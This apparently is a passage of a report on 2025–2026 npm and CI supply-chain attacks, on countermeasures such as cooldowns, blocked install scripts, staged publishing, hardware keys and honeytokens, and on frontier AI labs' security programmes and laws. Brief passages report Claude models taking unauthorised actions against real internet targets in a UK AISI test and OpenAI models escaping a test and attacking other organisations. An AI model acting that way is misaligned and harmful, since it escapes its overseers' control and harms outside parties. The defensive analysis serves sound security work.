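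Researchers found the recent attacks mostly by scanning new releases, which security companies do whether or not their customers have installed them. Automated scanners flagged all 84 TanStack versions within six minutes. Since July 2026, npm has also scanned packages before anyone can install them, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). The scan typically takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

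Scanners still miss some malware because, as Datadog notes, tools of this kind recognise it only if someone has written rules for the signs it leaves. npm also can't block everything that looks odd, because it receives more than 30,000 packages a day, and GitHub calculates that wrongly flagging even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases. Microsoft found the August worm in more than 400 packages after npm had announced the new scanning. The scanning may not have been fully in place by then, but the case suggests that a wait is still useful because it gives a second chance to catch what the first scan missed.

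One critic may have changed their mind about dependency cooldowns. In *On dependency cooldowns* (2025), insanitybit was "extremely doubtful" that waiting worked. By August 2026, a commenter with the same name was defending it, arguing that a wait gives scanners time to work and doesn't depend on up-to-date detection rules, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026).

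### Does waiting delay security fixes?

insanitybit's other complaint in 2025 was that companies which wait also get security fixes late, which they often can't afford. This is a real cost, because attackers may start exploiting a flaw as soon as its fix is public.

The newer tools avoid much of the delay to security fixes by treating them separately from other updates. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). npm 12, released in July 2026, warns the user when a waiting period is blocking a security fix and lets a company exempt particular packages, according to npm's release notes.

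These exceptions work less well when a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, because the tools treat the fix as an ordinary update. Permanently exempting a package also lets a malicious version of it through immediately, so approving one version at a time is safer.

A wait of one to three days is also short compared with the delays most companies already have. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which many developers were unaware of security warnings about their packages, or were reluctant to update even when they knew.

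### Blocking install scripts

Most of the npm malware of 2025 and 2026 ran from a script during installation. npm ran such scripts automatically until version 12, which came out on July 8, 2026 and skips them unless the project has approved them. An engineer can list the packages that have install scripts, approve the ones she trusts and save the list with the project's code, so that her colleagues get the same settings. pnpm made a similar change 18 months earlier.

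According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm now refuses by default to fetch packages directly from a Git repository or from another web address outside the registry. Previously, a package from a Git repository could include a settings file that let it run code even when the user had switched scripts off.

Either of these defaults would have stopped the npm malware in the TanStack attack. The poisoned packages needed npm to fetch an extra package from GitHub and run its installation script, and npm 12 would have done neither by default.

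npm 12 also blocks another method attackers were already using to run code during installation. Some packages contain a small file that makes npm compile a component, and earlier versions of npm did so even if the package listed no script. Socket describes several waves of malware that used this file to evade scanners that checked only for scripts.

Blocking install scripts can't stop malware that runs when a program loads the package, as Mistral's poisoned Python package did. On July 14, six days after npm 12 came out, Microsoft (2026) identified an attack on the AsyncAPI packages, a widely used set of npm tools, in which the malware also ran on loading. Blocking scripts still helps in such cases, because the malware may sit inactive on the disk for hours or days until someone runs the program, which gives the company time to learn of the attack.

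People may also approve scripts without checking them. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, compares the new approval step to browser permission prompts, which people in a hurry tend to click through. It also points to VS Code, which in January 2026 stopped automatically running tasks stored in a project's files. Attackers kept planting such tasks after the change. This is weak evidence that the change failed, because planting a file takes almost no effort and some users will have older versions or will have allowed the tasks.

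The August worm ran from an installation script, a month after npm 12 had disabled such scripts by default. It could presumably infect only people who used an older version of npm or a different package manager, or who had allowed its scripts. Microsoft recommends both upgrading to npm 12 and setting a waiting period before newly published package versions can be installed. Using both is sensible because the waiting period also protects against malware that doesn't start from an installation script, and blocking scripts stops script-based malware that nobody has found yet.

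### Approved lists of editor extensions

A company can limit its engineers to an approved list of editor extensions. In VS Code, the list can specify publishers, individual extensions or particular versions. The list keeps out obscure extensions and imitations of popular ones.

A list of approved extensions would probably not have protected GitHub from the malicious Nx Console update, since many companies would have approved such a popular extension from a legitimate publisher. To stop a malicious update, a company has to approve exact versions, or turn off automatic updates and wait before accepting new ones. The malicious version was available for less than an hour, so even a one-hour wait would have been enough. Somebody also has to maintain the list, and engineers will press for exceptions.

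### Short-lived tokens and human approval

A token that expires quickly is less useful to a thief who tries to use it days after stealing it. npm revoked its old permanent tokens in December 2025, and a command-line login now lasts two hours, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). Tokens that can publish packages now last at most 90 days, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025).

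TanStack had gone further and kept no publishing token, but its pipeline could obtain a new one, and the attacker's code was already running inside the pipeline. According to the timeline in TanStack's postmortem, the first poisoned packages reached npm eight seconds before the job that supplied the token ended. A short token lifetime limits what a thief can do later and elsewhere, but this attacker used the token inside the pipeline while the job was still running.

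According to the postmortem, which traeai reproduces, the missing safeguard was a review of each release. Once a project has set up this kind of publishing, any code that runs in the workflow can obtain a publishing token. In May 2026, npm added an optional review step called staged publishing. The pipeline can upload a new version, but users can't install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. An attacker who hijacked the pipeline would then also have to get past the maintainer, who might well be suspicious of 42 packages awaiting approval after a failed release.

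Release approval has to depend on something malware can't copy. In LiteLLM's October attack, the thief started the release with one engineer's stolen token and approved it with another's. npm still has a similar gap because some of its tokens can skip the second factor, and the August worm checked stolen tokens for this ability. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) reports that such tokens can no longer add maintainers or create new tokens. They can still publish directly until a change planned for January 2027.

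GitHub also changed two defaults in June 2026 that TanStack's attacker had relied on. According to GitHub, when a workflow is started by a commonly exploited trigger, its standard component for downloading a project's code now refuses to fetch code from a stranger's fork unless the project opts in. Workflows that outsiders can trigger also can no longer write to the cache that release pipelines use. Either change would probably have stopped the attack. Both apply automatically, whereas staged publishing protects only projects that turn it on.

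By default, npm also blocks an important account from making changes for 72 hours after someone changes its email address or uses a recovery code, to give the real owner time to notice a takeover. InfoQ quotes one developer who thinks this is far too short for anyone on holiday. Another described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for $8, which could have given them control of code used by roughly 70,000 companies. Even a longer delay doesn't help if the real owner no longer reads email at the account's address.

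Many developers would prefer that authors sign packages with their own keys, which would stop a thief who had only a publishing token. But as a commenter quoted by InfoQ objected, a hijacked pipeline that holds the signing key will sign the malware too.

### Keys held in hardware

A hardware key, or the security chip in a laptop, holds a private key and signs requests with it without releasing it, so malware can't copy the key as it could an SSH key stored in a file. Many hardware keys also require the user to touch them, so malware can't use them silently.

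In a year-long study of attempts to hijack accounts, published in 2019, Google and researchers from New York University and the University of California, San Diego tested how well hardware security keys resist fake login pages. A code sent by text message blocked 76% of targeted attacks, and a prompt on the user's phone blocked 90%. Nobody who used only security keys fell for targeted phishing. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that npm users could no longer set up one-time codes as a second factor, and recommended passkeys, which work on the same principle as hardware keys.

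The study measured attacks on logins. A hardware key doesn't protect a session that is already open, because a thief who copies the session cookie doesn't have to log in. CircleCI's attacker got past two-factor login this way.

Hardware keys can still help after a laptop is infected if the company requires employees to touch the key again before a sensitive action, such as releasing software or creating a new token. But malware that controls the laptop could wait until an employee is about to approve a legitimate request and substitute its own.

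### Sessions tied to one device

Device-bound sessions extend the protection of a hardware key to the cookie. They work roughly like this:

1. When the engineer logs in, her browser creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in the laptop's security chip and sends the public key to the website.
2. The website gives the browser a cookie that lasts only a few minutes.
3. Before the cookie expires, the website sends the browser a challenge. The chip signs it with the private key, and the website issues a new cookie.
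4. A thief who has copied the cookie to another computer can't sign the challenge, so the stolen session soon ends.

Google's version, called Device Bound Session Credentials, became generally available in Chrome on Windows in April 2026, and Google said Macs would follow. Until then, it won't cover most engineers at companies where they mainly use Macs. Websites must also add support for it, and few have. Microsoft offers similar protection for company logins to some of its own Windows applications. Google reported a significant fall in session theft where it used an early version, but gave no figures.

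Tying a session to the device protects it less while the malware is still on the laptop. An attacker who can control the computer remotely can use the engineer's session from there, where the chip will sign each renewal. Malware already present when she logs in might also register its own key. Most rented stealers copy what they find and then delete themselves, so tying the session to the device should work well against them. It does not protect access tokens and API keys stored in files, which developer stealers mainly target.

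### Narrow permissions and disposable machines

Limiting which repositories a token can read reduces how much a thief can steal, however quickly they act, but permissions are hard to keep narrow. LiteLLM's staff, for example, gave their agents an owner's token, and GitHub's permissions can't restrict a token to reading only part of a single large repository like OpenAI's.

Some companies have engineers write and test code on a remote computer or in a temporary environment that they delete afterwards. A poisoned package runs there, away from the browser cookies and personal files on the laptop. The temporary environment can hold an access token for just one project, and deleting the environment removes any malware designed to persist there.

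However, the remote machine needs some credentials to be useful, and malware can steal those in seconds. Many build pipelines already run each job on a new machine and delete it afterwards, but the TanStack attacker still obtained a publishing token from one such machine and poisoned later ones through the cache they shared. The worm saves its settings files in the repository, so they would return each time an engineer created a new environment from it. An engineer who logs in to the remote machine through her ordinary browser also has a cookie on her laptop that a thief can steal.

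No published study seems to measure how much either approach reduces theft.

### Planted false credentials

A company can leave a fake key, often called a honeytoken or canary token, on an engineer's laptop or in a repository and set an alarm for when someone tries to use it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so there should be few false alarms.

Decoy credentials are particularly well suited to detecting the recent worms. Microsoft found that the August worm tested stolen credentials by connecting to Amazon's cloud, GitHub and other services. A decoy Amazon key could have triggered an alert within minutes of the infection, while the worm was still running.

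An alarm might also have helped CrowdSec. Somebody tried the real Amazon key in August, and if that key or a fake one beside it had raised an alarm, the company would have learned of the theft a month sooner, though still almost three months after it happened.

The false key doesn't prevent anything by itself, and the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing was stolen. A thief who only wants the source code may never try the key, and one who buys a stealer log may try only the logins that look valuable. Some tools for testing stolen keys can recognise common decoys without setting them off. The alarm is also useless if nobody sees it in time, so at any hour it has to reach someone who can isolate the laptop and cancel its sessions.

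### Which stage each measure interrupts

| Measure | Stage it interrupts | Main way past it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged publishing | Release of a malicious package | A maintainer approves it by mistake | None published |
| Waiting period | Download of a new version | Malware that nobody finds in time; a setting that isn't active | Past attack timelines only |
| Blocked install scripts | Start of the malware | Code that runs when a program loads the package | None published |
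| Approved extensions | Installation through the editor | A malicious update to an approved extension | None published |
| Remote or disposable machines | Theft of other credentials on the laptop | Theft of the credentials on the temporary machine | None published |
| Hardware keys | Copying of private keys; fake login pages | A stolen cookie from an open session | No targeted phishing succeeded in Google's 2019 study |
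| Device-bound sessions | Use of a stolen cookie elsewhere | Malware that acts from the infected laptop | Google reports a fall, without figures |
| Short-lived tokens | Later use of a stolen token | A thief or worm that acts at once | None published |
| Narrow repository permissions | Copying of code | One repository that holds most of the code | None published |
| Planted credentials | Undetected use of stolen secrets | A thief who never tries them | None published |

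## What frontier AI developers have put in place

Frontier AI developers have published much more about protecting model weights than about protecting source code or employees' laptops. In the thefts of May 2026, attackers started on laptops and reached source code. Some of the developers' measures would still help against a stolen token, and OpenAI sped up several of them in response to a poisoned software package.

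### OpenAI

After a malicious Axios package ran in its signing pipeline in March 2026, OpenAI sped up the rollout of three controls: a waiting period for new packages, software that checks where packages come from, and stronger protection for the credentials in its build pipeline. Each protects laptops, code or software releases. OpenAI had not finished the rollout when the TanStack attack infected the two employees' devices.

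In its May 13 statement, the company gave no completion date and did not say how many devices already had the new settings. A waiting period for new packages is harder to apply across a company than on one laptop, partly because a blanket delay can block internal packages on the day the company releases them.

OpenAI's best-documented protections for weights appear in its June 2024 description of the systems on which it trains models. More than one person had to approve access to the storage that held sensitive weights, and the research systems could send data only to approved destinations. A thief with an engineer's cloud login could have read the weights only if that engineer already had approval, and would still have had to get them past the limits on outgoing traffic. These controls do not protect code on GitHub.

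In 2025 OpenAI was expanding its security programme, as it wrote in *Security on the path to AGI*, and brought in SpecterOps to run continuous simulated attacks. According to SecurityWeek, these covered its corporate, cloud and production systems. Employees' laptops and office accounts are part of the corporate systems, where the May attack began.

The largest effort in 2026 was an internal "code red", described in OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*. More than 250 people looked for flaws in over 100 areas of the company's services and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. AI agents did much of the work, searching for possible flaws, trying to reproduce them in isolated copies of the software and writing the fixes. The agents reproduced 19.5% of the findings, and after this step only 0.81% were false alarms. Later checks showed that some fixes had been added to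 the code but were not yet running on all the servers.

This work dealt with flaws in OpenAI's services, like the one that had helped the Hacktron researchers reach the monorepo in July. It could stop an intruder from getting further with a stolen login, but it doesn't keep malware off a laptop or make a copied GitHub token expire.

Reuters, in an article that AsiaOne republished, cited one unnamed person as saying that the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure. OpenAI has since said that 25% of its product engineers took part in its last security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). The two statements probably describe the same event, although "production" and "product" engineers may not be the same people, and a sprint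 sounds more temporary than a reassignment.

On November 2, OpenAI promised another sprint, in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, will test OpenAI's defences using OpenAI's models. As of November 3, it had not announced a start date. OpenAI also plans to more than quadruple its rewards for reports of critical flaws, which might well attract more researchers.

Some of the measures that would best protect source code are known mainly from anonymous sources. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people close to the company, that OpenAI had reduced the number of staff who could see new algorithms and kept some of its technology on computers without an internet connection. OpenAI has confirmed in general terms that it restricts access to sensitive work, but it is not publicly known how much of its monorepo the restrictions cover.

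### Anthropic

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The security half of these protections is meant to stop sophisticated attackers, other than states, from stealing model weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* mentions more than 100 controls and names a handful. Two people must authorise access to weights, changes to important systems go through a stricter procedure, and a preliminary limit applies to outgoing traffic.

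Another of the named controls, binary allowlisting, lets endpoints (normally employees' computers) run only approved programs. This should block most fake installers, because nobody has approved the stealer inside. It would probably do less against a poisoned npm package, whose malicious script can run inside a program that the company has allowed because engineers need it.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before activating it. The standard no longer required protection against employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. It presumably still covers an outsider who steals such an employee's session, but the two cases are hard to separate in practice because the thief has the employee's permissions.

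Anthropic started a broader hardening effort in April 2026. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences because its Mythos model was an attractive target for well-resourced attackers, its staff were using autonomous agents on a large scale, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers temporarily left model training, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

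The results that Anthropic lists include:

- fewer human and automated accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data
- computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default
- internal services that check each other's identity before they communicate
- closer monitoring of the machines in its infrastructure, so that unexpected behaviour shows up as it happens

The first of these is a good defence against infostealers. If an engineer has to request access to weights each time she needs it, a token copied from her laptop when she has no approved access will not open them. Blocking outgoing traffic protects weights and also makes it harder for an infostealer on a cluster to send out any keys it finds. The list does not mention laptops or source code repositories, although Anthropic names theft of intellectual property among the usual risks.

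Anthropic did this work partly to stop thieves, but it was also worried that its own models might break out of its systems, or that somebody might use them to break in. According to a security blogger's notes, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the main cause of changes throughout Anthropic's report, including its appendix on weight security, was a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude models took unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet. Many of the defences against thieves also help contain models, since a cluster that cannot send data out hinders both a thief and an escaping model. A waiting period for packages does not help contain models, which may help explain why the labs write less about such measures.

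Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with target dates, partly redacted to avoid helping attackers. By January 1, 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activity and to use AI to search them for insider and other security threats. If the records include repository access, these searches could catch a thief using an engineer's account. By July 1, 2027, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements that protect its weights and training. Anthropic could meet that goal without completing the items that matter most for laptops.

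Anthropic postponed the first phase of two experimental projects from May 15 to September 30, 2026, to free people for general security hardening. One project was a prototype of a research environment cut off from outside networks. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it considered the prototype broadly complete and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had focused on measuring how much the isolation would slow its staff down and had not built matching physical security.

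In the roadmap, Anthropic promises to keep protections for comparable models at least as rigorous as they were in February 2026, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The same is true of any security programme, but it means outsiders can check only whether Anthropic has taken the steps, not whether they work.

#### The delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety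 concerns*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because the delay is a real sacrifice, it is better evidence of priorities than a statement would be. It gives Anthropic time to improve security, but the announcement did not name the improvements the company will make. The weights do not exist yet, but much of the code and many of the methods for training the model presumably do, and postponing the run does not protect them from an attacker with a stolen repository token.

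### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links the protection of a model's weights to what the model can do, using the security levels (SLs) from RAND's 2024 report. The February 2025 version recommended that the whole industry apply roughly SL2 to models that could greatly help with cyberattacks and SL4 to models that could fully automate AI research. Google DeepMind wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

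Google's general security covers code and laptops, presumably including DeepMind's. For more than a decade, Google has checked the employee's device as well as the login before granting access to internal systems. A thief who loads a stolen cookie onto another computer should usually fail this check, because that computer lacks the certificate Google issues to its own machines.

Google also keeps most of its code in a monorepo, on a system it built itself. Two of its engineers explained in 2016 that the system can restrict access to individual files, which GitHub's permissions cannot do. Google used this for important settings and business-critical algorithms, but more than 99% of the files were open to all its full-time engineers. A company can therefore protect the most valuable parts of a monorepo if it identifies them first.

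These controls did not stop Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a US jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets. Over about a year, Ding pasted material from confidential files into a notes program on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Device checks did not help because the laptop was authorized. Malware that copies files directly from an engineer's laptop would also be operating from an authorized device.

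### Mistral, Meta and xAI

Mistral lets anyone download the weights of many of its models. For those models, its remaining secrets are the training code, the data and the record of what its researchers tried, so the usual focus on protecting weights is a poor fit. Its public security information consists largely of certifications such as ISO 27001, for which outside auditors examine a company's security procedures. These audits can cover laptops and repositories, but the certificate does not show which controls the auditors found or how well they worked.

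In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to limit access to high-risk models to a core research team and to protect them against hacking and theft. Its Superintelligence Lab also works in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to a Financial Times source familiar with the company's plans (cited in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A closed building can keep colleagues from overhearing ideas, but it does not protect against someone using stolen credentials on GitHub, which is how hackers took Meta's code in the breach reported in October.

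xAI stated in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated attacker, other than a state, from stealing critical information about its models. It did not set out the controls behind this claim. There was reason for doubt earlier that year, when an xAI employee accidentally published an API key on GitHub that gave access to unreleased models. GitGuardian warned the employee on March 2, and the key still worked on April 30.

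The measures described so far differ in how firmly they are established and in what they protect:

| Developer | Measure | Status | Protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Package waiting period and provenance checks | Partly in use in May 2026 | Laptops and code |
| OpenAI | Stronger protection of pipeline credentials | Accelerated after March 2026; rollout unfinished in May | Code and releases |
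| OpenAI | Approval of access by more than one person | In use in 2024 | Weights |
| OpenAI | Fewer staff with access to new algorithms | Anonymous sources; confirmed only in general terms | Code and methods |
| OpenAI | Second security sprint with Cathedral | Promised, no date | Internal systems |
| Anthropic | Approved programs only | In use since May 2025 | Laptops |
| Anthropic | Two-person approval, limits on outgoing traffic | In use since May 2025 | Weights |
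| Anthropic | Fewer accounts with permanent access | In use in August 2026 | Weights and customer data |
| Anthropic | Central records of AI development | Promised for January 2027 | Potentially weights and code |
| Google DeepMind | Security level matched to a model's abilities | Recommended | Weights |
| Google | Device checks, file-level permissions | In use for many years | Laptops and code |
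| Meta | Closed building | Anonymous source | Conversations and equipment |
| xAI | Defence against attackers other than states | Claimed, without details | Information about models |

### Speed and the warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI employees took their security concerns to senior leaders and the board, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. The sources complained about the open access to code in the monorepo and said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its model-testing environments.

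The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed warnings about security to top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked other organisations. The executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. Emails are firmer evidence than people's memories of old conversations, and this account fits what Reuters heard. Both reports describe a company in which security work had to compete with release dates, though neither is mainly about laptops.

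Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher, blames competition for this. Security takes up engineers' time and slows researchers, who may have to wait for approval or lose sight of what other teams are doing. These drawbacks are immediate, while the benefit is a theft that does not happen, so a lab that tightens security may fall behind one that does not. Tighter security can also restrict relatively open research practices, which Reuters reported help labs recruit people and encourage creative work.

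OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". OpenAI also told Reuters, according to EconoTimes, that its internal tools now receive regular reviews. OpenAI's response is mostly about the present and the complaints are mostly about earlier years, so both may be accurate. The unfinished rollout in May 2026 partly supports the critics, because OpenAI had already identified the right control but was too slow to apply it.

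In 2026, Anthropic paused most new features in the spring and postponed a training run in the autumn. OpenAI announced internally that its sprint would take precedence over everything except critical business operations. Both companies gave up some speed, so DePue's claim that AI leaders can't sacrifice speed for security is too strong.

Amodei gives a reason competition might even help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals start to copy a practice once they lose candidates over it. This seems more likely to work for practices that outsiders can observe, such as a delayed training run, than for the settings on employees' laptops. Amodei also accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is "very real" and wants the law to block the training or release of models above certain thresholds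 unless safety and security keep up. Such a law would put the burden on every competitor at once. Google DeepMind seems to see the same problem, since it has said that its adoption might depend on what others do.

### Recruits from intelligence agencies

OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from the US intelligence community, according to Constantin's summary of the Financial Times. OpenAI recruited from the CIA. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. OpenAI's offices have turnstiles, areas with different access rules and "tented spaces" for restricted work.

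Anthropic has hired people for "internal risk" roles to watch its own staff. It also has a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic warned that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that foreign states might pressure employees after they joined.

These hires mainly address spies and disloyal staff. They may also help against infostealers, because an employee who copies hundreds of repositories and a thief who does so with that employee's token leave much the same records. But investigators would have to act within hours to limit a theft by malware, and insider investigations often take much longer.

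### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect the weights of unreleased models from unauthorised transfer or changes. The law sets no such requirement for source code or employees' devices. Developers must report theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so the law would not have required them to report the thefts of May 2026.

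The law also defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that figure, so they may fall outside some of these duties. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger to the public, though a complaint about an open monorepo might not count as one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its requirements are broadly similar to California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

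The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers employees' devices. Its safety and security chapter calls for multi-factor login, controls on portable drives and software that detects intrusions on company devices. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models and their physical infrastructure. METR (2025) used the safety and security chapter as the main basis for a sample framework that any developer may copy.

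OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign, although the AI Act still applies to it. The safety and security chapter treats employee devices as a route to the model. It has detailed rules on storing and accessing unreleased weights, but no equivalent rules for source code. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, such as the theft of its weights, within five days, but the theft of training code alone might not trigger that duty.
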